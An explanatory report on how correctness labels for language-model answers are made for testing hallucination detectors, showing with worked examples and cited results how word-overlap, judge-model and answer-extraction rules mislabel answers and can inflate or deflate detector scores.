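# How hallucination labels for language-model answers are made, and when they make detector results circular

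## Where the labels come from and what they are for

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things in fluent prose. Such output is usually called hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, which should be higher when the answer is hallucinated, so that users can distrust high-scoring answers or a system can withhold them. To test a detector, researchers need answers that they already know to be hallucinated or correct. The verdicts on those answers are the labels, and the procedure that produces them is the labeler. In most published work, the labeler is a short program or another language model that compares each answer with a stored reference answer and returns 1 for hallucinated or 0 for correct. Papers differ on which of the two they call "positive". In this report, it always means hallucinated.

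### One question through the pipeline

Question-answering datasets, such as TriviaQA (trivia) and NQ-Open (real Google searches), pair questions with reference answers, for example "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris". In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that most reference answers in the datasets they examined were one or two words long.

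A language model then answers the question without access to the reference. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) generate one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model pick its most likely words, and treat this as the model's best answer. Some detectors also measure how much the model's answers vary, so the researchers generate ten more at temperature 1. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several detectors, uses the same setup. The label therefore applies to one answer, while the detector may compute its score from ten other answers to the same question.

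The labeler compares the best answer, say "It's Paris", with "Paris" and returns 0. Researchers can use this label to train a detector, to score one, or both. Farquhar and colleagues take 400 questions from each dataset for training and another 400 for testing. Labels can also be used for tuning, which is less obvious. Semantic entropy, described below, has no trained parts of its own and needs no labels to run. But when Farquhar and colleagues applied it to biographies, they chose the model that compares meanings partly because it gave the best detector performance on the training questions, and that performance depended on the labels.

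### Three kinds of detector

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The negative of that product is one of the simplest detector scores reviewed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025). Each probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to be less probable whatever they assert. Perplexity, a related score, averages over tokens to offset this. For another score, P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer, in some runs beside several of its other attempts, and asked whether the answer was true. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the token "True".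 It measures confidence, so a detector uses it with the sign reversed.

Other detectors look for agreement among samples. A model with a settled answer tends to repeat it, while a guessing model produces something different each time. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and agree in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. They sample several answers and pass them in pairs, each with the question attached, to an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The probabilities within a group are then added up, and the score is the entropy over groups:

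SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the groups c.

In their worked example, the answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the two Paris answers form one group with probability 0.9, and semantic entropy falls to 0.33, while entropy over wordings stays at 0.94. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

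A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so semantic entropy will be low. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they aim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. But both kinds of error are labelled 1, so a repeated misconception counts against the detector. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations.

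A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Farquhar and colleagues built one as a baseline, using logistic regression to predict from the model's final hidden state whether the model answered correctly. It is a simpler version of P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the language model and trained the model itself to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Probes need labels for both training and scoring. P(True) can also need labels for its prompt, in which Farquhar and colleagues put up to 20 example questions, each with a verdict on a proposed answer.

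None of these methods takes as input the reference for the question being judged. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports the same of five well-known detector papers, which use the references only to construct the labels. The detector and the labeler can still depend on the same thing, such as the length of the answer, even though they look independent because the detector works from the model and the labeler works from the reference.

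### Measuring a detector and measuring a labeler

The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector reaches 1 and a useless one 0.5. Five invented answers are enough to compute it:

| Answer | Detector score | True status | Label |
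|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | hallucinated | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | correct | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | hallucinated | 1 |
| D | 0.3 | correct | 0 |
| E | 0.1 | correct | 0 |

Two of the answers, A and C, are actually hallucinated and the other three are correct, which makes six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The detector scores A above B, D and E, and C above D and E but below B. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.83. But a researcher who has only the labels will count B as hallucinated. There are still six pairs (A, B and C against D and E), and the detector ranks all of them correctly, so its measured AUROC is 1. If the labeler instead got B right and missed A, C would be the only answer labeled hallucinated. C outscores two of the other four answers, so the same detector's measured AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

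AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare detectors whose scores have different units. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for the probe. Researchers in this field compete over gaps of about 0.1. Kuhn and colleagues reverse the direction when they define AUROC, giving correct answers the higher uncertainty. This must be a slip, since they also write that very uncertain answers should be less likely to be correct.

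To measure a labeler, researchers compare its labels with a more trusted set, normally made by people. Precision is the share of answers marked hallucinated that really are hallucinated, which is two out of three in the table. Recall is the share of truly hallucinated answers that the labeler marks, here two out of two. Both depend on which class is positive. If correct answers were the positive class, the same labels would have a precision of 1 and a recall of two thirds, so figures from papers that use different positive classes need converting before they can be compared.

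Cohen's kappa does not have that problem. It starts from plain agreement, which in the table is four out of five, or 0.8, and removes what two unconnected labelers would reach by luck. The labeler marks 60% of the answers as hallucinated and the truth is 40%, so chance alone would give 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the labeler covers:

κ = (0.8 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.62.

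Two people independently labeled 300 answers for Valjakka and colleagues and agreed on 271 of them, about 90%, with a kappa of 0.808. Automatic labelers often agree with people much less than that.

### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

Whether a labeler is wrong depends on how hallucination is defined, and two definitions are in use. Valjakka and colleagues state both formally. Here, R is the reference answer or the set of accepted answers, and an answer is treated as a collection of claims c. R ⊨ c means that the reference is enough to establish c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts c.

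- Reference faithfulness: the label is 1 if the answer contains some claim c for which R ⊨ c fails.
- Factual correctness: the label is 1 if the answer contains some claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or which is specific and false.

A specific claim is one that somebody could look up, such as a date, a name or a number. It counts as false if annotators judge it so after comparing the answer with the reference and, if that doesn't settle it, consulting outside sources. A false detail still counts when the answer is otherwise right. The definitions differ because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, and a reference of one or two words supports almost nothing.

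Four kinds of answer to the question about France show where this matters:

| Answer, with "Paris" as the reference | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct core alone: "Paris." | 0 | 0 |
| Correct core plus a false detail: "Paris, founded in 1887." | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong core: "Lyon." | 1 | 1 |
| Correct core plus a true detail absent from the reference: "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | 1 | 0 |

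The criteria disagree only on the remark about the Seine. Reference faithfulness marks the answer as hallucinated because the word "Paris" does not establish the remark, while factual correctness does not mark it because the remark is true. The same happens with vague additions such as "Paris, a city of many moods", which are unsupported but too unspecific to be false. As long as the reference is true, reference faithfulness marks every answer that factual correctness marks, plus some others. If a detector is meant to catch false answers, labeling by reference faithfulness will therefore produce too many 1s, and the extra ones will fall on answers that volunteer additional information.

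The right criterion depends on the task. Faithfulness is the right test when a model summarizes a document or answers from retrieved passages, because the reader may want nothing beyond the source. Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to open-domain questions, where the reference is a short answer key and the aim is to check whether the answer is true. Their definition of factual correctness also relies on that key, so a claim that contradicts it gets a 1 even when the key is outdated or wrong.

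Refusals don't fit either definition well. "I am not sure" makes no claim that could fail, so under the formulas it should get a 0, which is how Valjakka and colleagues' annotators label it. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues ask GPT-4 whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one, and the natural reply for a refusal is no. The last two kinds of label record whether the model answered the question correctly, so a detector can raise its score just by identifying refusals. This probably has little effect on Farquhar and colleagues' sentence-length results, because they rarely saw refusals from the models they used there.

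### The rules published papers use

Ielanskyi and colleagues list the evaluation protocols of 14 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Five of them label answers with some version of ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores. Another five use a language-model judge, and two of those also use F1, another overlap score. One paper uses F1 alone, one uses a translation metric, and only two rely on human labels.

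The table below gives the rules in more detail for six detector papers, including the two on semantic entropy. Of the other four, Duan and colleagues (2024) weight tokens by their importance to the meaning, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the model's internal states to measure consistency among samples, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) estimate how densely other samples surround an answer in meaning, and Yin and colleagues (2024) also work from internal representations. The table gives the rules for these four as Valjakka and colleagues report them. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference in the same order.

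| Detector paper | An answer counts as correct if |
|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L is above 0.3 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, short phrases | F1 word overlap is above 0.5 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, full sentences | GPT-4 replies that it means the same as the reference |
| Farquhar and colleagues, biographies | the researchers judge the claim true (150 claims, 45 of them false) |
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L, or in other runs the similarity of sentence embeddings, is above 0.5 |
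| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L is above 0.5; as a separate measure, embedding similarity is above 0.9 |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L is above 0.3 |
| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L is at least 0.5; as checks, ROUGE-L of at least 0.3, or an entailment model finds that the answer follows from the reference |

Valjakka and colleagues classify the rules of the last four papers, and the GPT-4 comparison for full sentences, as reference faithfulness. They treat the biographies separately because people check each claim there for truth. The classification is fair in that none of the rules it covers requires evidence beyond the reference. The same is true of the two overlap rules at the top of the table. But "faithfulness" overstates what an overlap score tests, because the score does not separate an answer into claims.

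Later papers misreport some of these rules. Santilli and colleagues swap two thresholds, giving 0.5 for the ROUGE-L rule of Kuhn and colleagues and 0.3 for the F1 rule of Farquhar and colleagues, when the original papers use 0.3 and 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* credits its ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 to Farquhar and colleagues, but their methods section describes the F1 rule and the GPT-4 prompt. The threshold matches the 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. For Qiu and Miikkulainen, Santilli and colleagues list thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, while Valjakka and colleagues list only 0.3. Such differences can change a label. "Paris, founded in 1887" has four words, one of which matches the reference, and its ROUGE-L score in F1 form is 0.4. The answer therefore counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3 and as a hallucination at 0.5.

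## Labels from word overlap with the reference answer

An overlap labeler counts the words that an answer shares with the reference and marks the answer as hallucinated if it shares too few. Eight of the 14 papers that Ielanskyi and colleagues list make at least some of their labels this way. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) attributes the popularity of such scores to their simplicity and adds that they often match human judgments poorly. The size of the mismatch depends mostly on the length of the answers.

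### The case for counting words

Counting words takes very little computation, even for a dataset of many thousands of answers. The same answer, reference and threshold always produce the same label, so other researchers can reproduce it years later. Labels from a commercial language model are harder to reproduce because its owner can change or withdraw it. Labeling by word overlap also doesn't require a second model, so it avoids any errors that model would make.

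In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) defend the method. They count an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5, and they compare this to grading a short-answer exam by keywords. They think it works best when the answers are short and many of them are correct. They thought embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, was more error-prone, because an extra modifier can make two equivalent answers look different. They also thought an entailment model would make labeling much more complicated. For long answers and conversations of several turns, they recommend something more robust than ROUGE-L.

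The sample answers from Wang and colleagues show the method working. Asked for the first man in space, the model answers "yuri gagarin", where the reference has only "gagarin". Asked what percentage of the world died in the Second World War, it answers "3%", where the reference has "about 3%". An exact comparison would reject both answers, while ROUGE-L gives each of them 0.67. When the model says the sphenoid bone is in the "brain" and the reference is "skull", ROUGE-L gives zero. Still, Wang and colleagues base their verdict on reading individual cases, and they need the labels to support fine distinctions. For each of the three models they test, their detector's average AUROC is only 0.002 to 0.003 higher than the next best detector's.

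Kuhn and colleagues compared their labels with human ones. They read 200 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a dataset in which the model answers questions about a paragraph in front of it. Labels from the rule "ROUGE-L above 0.3" were right for 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. The two results are further apart than they look. By the same rule, the model gets about half of TriviaQA right, so two unconnected labelers would agree about half the time, and 96% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92. On CoQA it gets 82% right. A labeler that marked every answer as correct would already agree with people about 82% of the time, and kappa is only about 0.62. (Both kappas assume that people found about as many correct answers as the rule did.)

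The prompt probably helped ROUGE-L work better on TriviaQA. Kuhn and colleagues put ten example questions before each real one, with answers such as "Crawford" and "James Stewart", and cut off the model's output if it began to invent another question. The examples push the model towards names and short phrases, which suit ROUGE-L best.

Researchers who use overlap labels also argue that their conclusions hold at other thresholds. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues' AUROC for semantic entropy stays between 0.828 and 0.835 whether they require ROUGE-L above 0.3, ROUGE-L above 0.5 or an exact match, although the share of answers counted as correct falls from 51% to 39%. *Semantic Density* (2024), by Qiu and Miikkulainen, uses a threshold of 0.3, and its detector keeps its lead at thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. Testing several thresholds is probably why later papers disagree about its labelling rule.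 *FUSE* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, reports a similar check and prefers ROUGE-L to exact match because ROUGE-L tolerates paraphrases and partly correct answers.

These checks test only the choice of threshold, because they all use the same score. If ROUGE-L ranks a long correct answer below a short wrong one, no threshold can label both correctly. The results are also less stable on CoQA, where answers are longer and more varied. When the criterion for a correct answer changes from ROUGE-L above 0.3 to an exact match, semantic entropy's AUROC falls from 0.767 to 0.675, and its lead over length-normalized entropy, which ignores meaning, shrinks from 0.014 to 0.002.

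### ROUGE-L step by step

Suppose a question asks who composed the music for a film, and the reference answer is "Ennio Morricone". A model answers, "The music for the film was written by the Italian composer Ennio Morricone." Labeling this answer with ROUGE-L takes five steps.

1. Split both texts into words, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. The answer has n = 13 words and the reference has m = 2.
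2. Find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is "ennio morricone", so its length L is 2.
3. Compute precision, L/n = 2/13, and recall, L/m = 2/2. These describe the words of one answer, whereas the precision and recall of a labeler describe a whole set of labels.
4. Combine the two into F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. This simplifies to 2L/(n + m), which is 4/15, or 0.27.
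5. Compare the result with the threshold. At 0.3 the answer falls short, so its label is 1, hallucinated.

The answer is correct, so the label is wrong. Suppose the model had instead answered "Ennio Moretti". One of its two words matches, so L = 1 and F1 = 2/4 = 0.5, and the rule counts this wrong name as correct. A rule that requires at least 0.5, as in Wang and colleagues' paper, would also accept it, and only a rule that requires more than 0.5 would reject it. *The Illusion of Progress* gives a real example of the same error. For a question about how many episodes a television season had, the reference was "24 episodes", and the answer "23 episodes" also scores 0.5.

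Token F1, which Farquhar and colleagues use for short phrases, has the same formula as ROUGE-L but counts shared words in any order. If the reference is "Ennio Morricone", the answer "Morricone, Ennio" scores 1 by token F1 and 0.5 by ROUGE-L. The two scores are normally equal when an answer contains the whole reference word for word, so the answer's length then affects both equally.

### How long a correct answer can be

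Take a correct answer that contains the entire reference. Then L = m, and the score is 2m/(n + m). The answer fails when this is below the threshold t:

2m/(n + m) < t, which is the same as n > m(2 − t)/t.

The limit is about 5.7 times the reference's length at t = 0.3 and 3 times at t = 0.5. The table gives the longest correct answer that can pass, if a score equal to the threshold counts as a pass.

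| Threshold | Limit on n | One-word reference | Two-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19m | 19 words | 38 words |
| 0.3 | 5.7m | 5 words | 11 words |
| 0.5 | 3m | 3 words | 6 words |
| 1.0 | m | 1 word | 2 words |

Most references are one or two words long, so these limits are tight. The six-word answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, against the reference "Paris", so it counts as a hallucination at a threshold of 0.3. Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to treat this sentence and the single word "Paris" as the same answer, but the labeler in their paper gives them opposite labels.

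The limit is the best case because it assumes the answer uses the reference's own words. A correct paraphrase can score zero at any length. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about what a topographic map shows, where the reference is "Relief" and the answer is "Elevation".

Length also affects how wrong answers are labeled. "It was Ennio Moretti" has four words and scores 2/6, or 0.33, which passes at 0.3. "The composer was Ennio Moretti" has five words, scores 0.29 and fails. Both answers are wrong, but the second is labeled correctly only because it is longer. With a one-word reference, a wrong answer can pass only if it contains that word, as "not Paris" does. Overall, the rule tends to mark long answers as hallucinated whether or not they are true. Several detectors also give long answers high hallucination scores, so these labeling errors can make a detector look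 better than it is.

One way to avoid this is to use recall alone. Recall is L/m, so a correct answer that contains the reference scores 1 however long it is. This is closer to the exam in Wang and colleagues' comparison, since a teacher looking for keywords doesn't usually deduct marks for the rest of the sentence. But recall ignores everything else in the answer, including any wrong answers. "Ennio Morricone, John Williams, Nino Rota, Hans Zimmer or Bernard Herrmann" has a recall of 1, and a model could pass almost any question by listing enough candidates.

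F1 is supposed to prevent this by penalizing extra words, but it does so poorly at a threshold of 0.3. The list of five composers has 11 words and scores 4/13, or 0.31, so it counts as correct, while the 13-word sentence that names only Morricone counts as incorrect. F1 penalizes each extra word equally, whether it is part of another candidate's name or just a verb.

Questions with several right answers cause a related problem. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a question about which genes affect a patient's response to the drug warfarin has 12 accepted answers. The model answered "VKORC1 and CYP2C9", which they count as correct. If each gene is a separate reference, this three-word answer scores exactly 0.5 and only just passes. If the model had also named a third accepted gene, the score would have dropped to 0.4, and the more complete answer would have been labelled a hallucination.

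### Comparison with human labels

*The Illusion of Progress* gives some idea of how often such errors occur. Three annotators judged 200 answers that Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, gave to NQ-Open questions. They classified each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as incorrect. The annotators agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.799). The researchers then compared the human labels with labels from ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and from a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini.

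| Labeler | Precision | Recall | Kappa | Marked, of 70 hallucinated | Marked, of 130 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 | 67 | 100 |
| Language-model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 | 67 | 24 |

The paper reports the first three figures in each row and calls the third "agreement". The counts in the last two columns are reconstructed, and they reproduce all the reported figures if "agreement" means Cohen's kappa. ROUGE-L and the judge each missed three hallucinated answers. They differed on the correct answers, about three quarters of which ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated. Marking all 200 answers as hallucinated would have given a precision of 0.35, only slightly below ROUGE-L's 0.401.

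The text of the paper has not always matched this table. The first version of *The Illusion of Progress* says that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, when the reverse is true. The published version corrects that paragraph but repeats the mistake in the next one. The table is more reliable, because its figures are consistent with each other and with the abstract. The discussion section also says that overlap metrics consistently reward fluent false answers, but ROUGE-L accepted only three false answers in this sample. An appendix correctly identifies the most frequent error as a low score for a correct but wordy answer. In one of its examples, the 12-word answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 against the reference "1813".

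The precision figures do not describe NQ-Open as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. They must also have included answers on which the two agreed, although an appendix gives the impression that they didn't. If exactly one of the two labelers had marked each answer, their recalls would add up to 1, but each is 0.957. The counts imply between 76 and 130 disagreements among the 200 answers.

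The rates for the full dataset give a rough upper bound on ROUGE-L's precision against the judge's labels. Without example answers in the prompt, ROUGE-L counts 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct and the judge counts 39.0%, so ROUGE-L labels 92.2% as hallucinated and the judge labels 61.0%. Even if ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinated every answer that the judge did, its precision would be at most 0.66. That is better than 0.401, but at least a third of its hallucination labels would still be wrong by the judge's standard.

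Errors like these have led some researchers to stop using overlap labels. *CHORD* (2026), a detector paper, uses a language-model judge instead, on the grounds that correct answers can have low overlap and fluent wrong ones can have high overlap.

### BLEU, embeddings and trained metrics

A different similarity score might do better. *The Illusion of Progress* tests four of them alongside ROUGE:

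- BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the answer's word sequences, normally of one to four words, also occur in the reference, and it penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference.
- BERTScore works with embeddings. It pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. The cosine rules of Duan and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are simpler, in that they compare one embedding for each whole text.
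- SummaC uses an entailment model to check a summary against its source.
- UniEval is a model trained to evaluate text, and the researchers use its score for factual consistency.

BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval all need a second model, so they lose some of the appeal of word counting. The researchers compared each score with the judge's labels on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. SQuAD's questions come from passages, which the models do not see here. The table gives the average AUROC, which here measures how well each score separates the answers the judge labels correct from the rest. "Examples" are sample questions with short answers at the start of the prompt, and Llama is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

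| Score | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

*The Illusion of Progress* concludes that all of these metrics are inadequate, but ROUGE comes first in three of the four columns and a close second in the other. On this evidence, researchers who replace ROUGE with BERTScore because embeddings seem more semantic would get worse labels.

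BLEU probably performs poorly because some reference answers are too short for it. A two-word reference contains no sequence of three or four words, so without a correction for short texts, even the perfect answer "Ennio Morricone" gets a BLEU score of zero. The paper's precision and recall for BLEU are close to those of a labeler that marked every answer as hallucinated. For Mistral without examples, BLEU has a recall of 0.996 and a precision of 0.573, which is about the same as the share of those answers that the judge labels hallucinated (57%).

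AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which helps explain how ROUGE can do fairly well here and so badly in the human study. ROUGE ranks answers reasonably well, but 0.3 is a bad threshold for models that answer in sentences. Valjakka and colleagues try every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and choose the one that agrees best with human labels. A lower threshold would accept the 13-word sentence about Morricone, but no threshold can accept that sentence and reject "Ennio Moretti", which scores higher.

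This comparison treats the judge's labels as the truth, though the judge also makes errors. Some independent evidence supports preferring the judge. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six groups of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models. The metrics often failed to match human judgments, and evaluation by a language model, particularly GPT-4, gave the best results overall.

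### Whether example answers solve the problem

Defenders of overlap can reply that these problems concern long answers, which a good prompt prevents. The prompt without examples in *The Illusion of Progress* tells the model to answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often ignored this instruction. The second prompt adds five example questions with very short answers, such as "Paris", "100" and "Cheetah". If the defenders are right, ROUGE-L and the judge should agree on how many answers are correct with this prompt.

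| Dataset and model | No examples: ROUGE-L | No examples: judge | Five examples: ROUGE-L | Five examples: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama | 24.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| SQuAD, Llama | 20.2% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 18.3% |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 58.8% | 71.1% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 7.8% | 39.0% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 5.8% | 25.3% | 16.0% | 22.6% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 29.0% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 69.7% |

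The examples in the prompt reduce the difference. For Llama on NQ-Open, it falls from 19 percentage points to 1. For Mistral, it falls by more than half on every dataset, but about 15 points remain on NQ-Open and TriviaQA, so the same prompt still leaves many of Mistral's answers with wrong labels.

Even the result for Llama is less encouraging than it looks, because the two labelers' closer agreement comes largely from an increase in refusals, which both mark as hallucinated. ROUGE-L does so because a refusal shares almost no words with a name or a date. With the examples in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open, up from 139. The share of answers that ROUGE-L accepted there rose by only 4 points, while the share that the judge accepted fell by 14. On SQuAD the order reverses, and ROUGE-L accepts more of Llama's answers than the judge does.

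Similar totals can also hide errors that cancel out, so the individual labels are worth checking. Measured against the judge and averaged over the datasets, ROUGE's precision rises from 0.728 to 0.866 for Llama when the prompt includes examples. For Mistral it rises from 0.629 to 0.738, so even then the judge labels as correct about a quarter of the answers that ROUGE marks as hallucinated.

The detector results follow the same pattern. Effective rank, which measures how widely a model's internal states spread out, has a lower AUROC under the judge's labels than under ROUGE's. For Llama, the drop is 16.7% without examples and 4.2% with them. For Mistral, adding examples reduces the drop only from 20.8% to 15.9%, and the drop for perplexity hardly changes, from 22.4% to 20.0%. The drop for length-normalized entropy grows from 6.8% to 12.5%. Semantic entropy is the main exception, with a drop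 that shrinks from 8.9% to 2.4%.

A researcher who wants to use overlap labels therefore has to check that the model's answers are short, because a model may give long answers even when the prompt asks for short ones. When the model replies with only a name or a number, as Kuhn and colleagues' model mostly did on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L can be about as reliable as a person.

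## Labels from multiple-choice keys and exact answers

Some tasks don't need a similarity score such as ROUGE-L, because the dataset stores one letter, one number or a set of tests for each question. An answer is correct if it matches the letter or number, or passes the tests, and incorrect otherwise.

### The case for a fixed rule

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend tasks with "exact correctness", where a deterministic rule with no parameters decides whether an answer is correct. Labelers based on similarity do have parameters, such as ROUGE-L's threshold or a judge's prompt, and the choice can determine which detector scores best. The researchers showed this by picking the labeler that most favored each detector. Perplexity was among the top three detectors in 12.5% of cases when labels were averaged over several judges, and in 44.4% when the labeler was picked to favor it. An exact rule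 has no parameters to adjust in a detector's favor and, like word overlap, always gives the same answer the same label.

Their examples are code, mathematics and text written under constraints, all of which are hard to produce and easy to check. Comparing constrained text with a reference answer can be a mistake, because two sentences can both meet a requirement, such as a fixed number of words, and have nothing else in common. On COLLIE, a dataset of such tasks, most judges that compared answers with a reference produced a different ranking of the detectors from the exact check. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, came close to the exact check's ranking.

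Multiple-choice questions have the same appeal, since the labeler only has to check whether the model picked the right option. But this check is exact only after a program has found the answer in the model's output, and finding it takes further rules.

### Finding the letter

Researchers usually ask the model to end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". A regular expression (a text search pattern) extracts the letter, and the label is 0 if the letter matches the key. Researchers handle outputs with several letters or none in different ways. *EffGen* (2026) takes the first letter in the final answer, while *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) accepts an answer only if it contains exactly one letter. If the key is A, the reply "A or C" counts as correct under *EffGen*'s rule and as a hallucination under *SpatialViz-Bench*'s.

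When the pattern finds nothing, *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses a small language model to extract the answer, so some of its "exact" labels depend on a model. *ABCD* (2026) instead picks a random option, which on a ten-option question will be marked correct about one time in ten. Random picks should be rare for most of the models in *ABCD*, because its main pattern matched over 95% of their outputs on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. For two DeepSeek models, the main pattern matched only about 70–80%, mostly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces, though looser patterns could still match some of the rest.

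*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) found much larger errors. The study ran 36 open models on 15 tasks, asked them for a last line beginning "Final answer:", and compared labels from fixed rules with labels from a language-model judge. The judge had agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. The table gives results for five multiple-choice datasets and two math datasets (GSM8K and MATH). The last column, calculated from the models' average accuracy, shows how well a labeler would do by calling every answer a hallucination.

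| Dataset | Fixed rule agrees with judge | "Always hallucinated" agrees with judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 89.0% | 23.8% |
| MMLU | 88.1% | 38.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.7% | 55.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 26.4% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 39.8% |

On most of the multiple-choice datasets, about one label in ten is wrong by the judge's standard. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the fixed rule does no better than a labeler that ignores the answers.

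The fixed rules put Llama-3 8B's multiple-choice accuracy 23.3 points too low. Outputs that the pattern could not read account for only 0.9 of those points. The rest arose when the program compared the extracted text with the key. The pattern captured everything after "Final answer:", so an answer such as "C) 4 meters" probably failed to match the key "C" because of the extra words.

The size of the error also depends on the model. For the Gemma-3 models, the measured accuracy was within 0.3 points of the judge's. Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points and fell about 18 places in a ranking of 36, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B lost 3.2 points. A researcher who labeled Qwen3-32B's answers this way would wrongly mark at least 23.8% of them as hallucinated, and a detector trained on those labels could learn to recognize the model's formatting.

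### Comparing the options' probabilities

Researchers can avoid searching the text by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, has two scores of this kind. For MC1, each question has one true option and several false ones. The option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question counts as the model's choice, and the label is 0 if that option is true.

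For MC2, a question can have several true options. The score is the share of probability that falls on them:

MC2 = Σ P(a | q) over true options / Σ P(a | q) over all options.

Suppose the true options have probabilities 0.03 and 0.02, and the false ones 0.04 and 0.01. MC2 is then 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. If the MC1 version of the question keeps the true option with 0.03 and both false ones, the false option with 0.04 is the most probable, so it counts as the model's answer and the model gets a 1. Turning MC2 into a label requires a threshold, which is the kind of parameter that exact rules are supposed to remove. Both scores also tend to favor short options, since longer texts are usually less probable.

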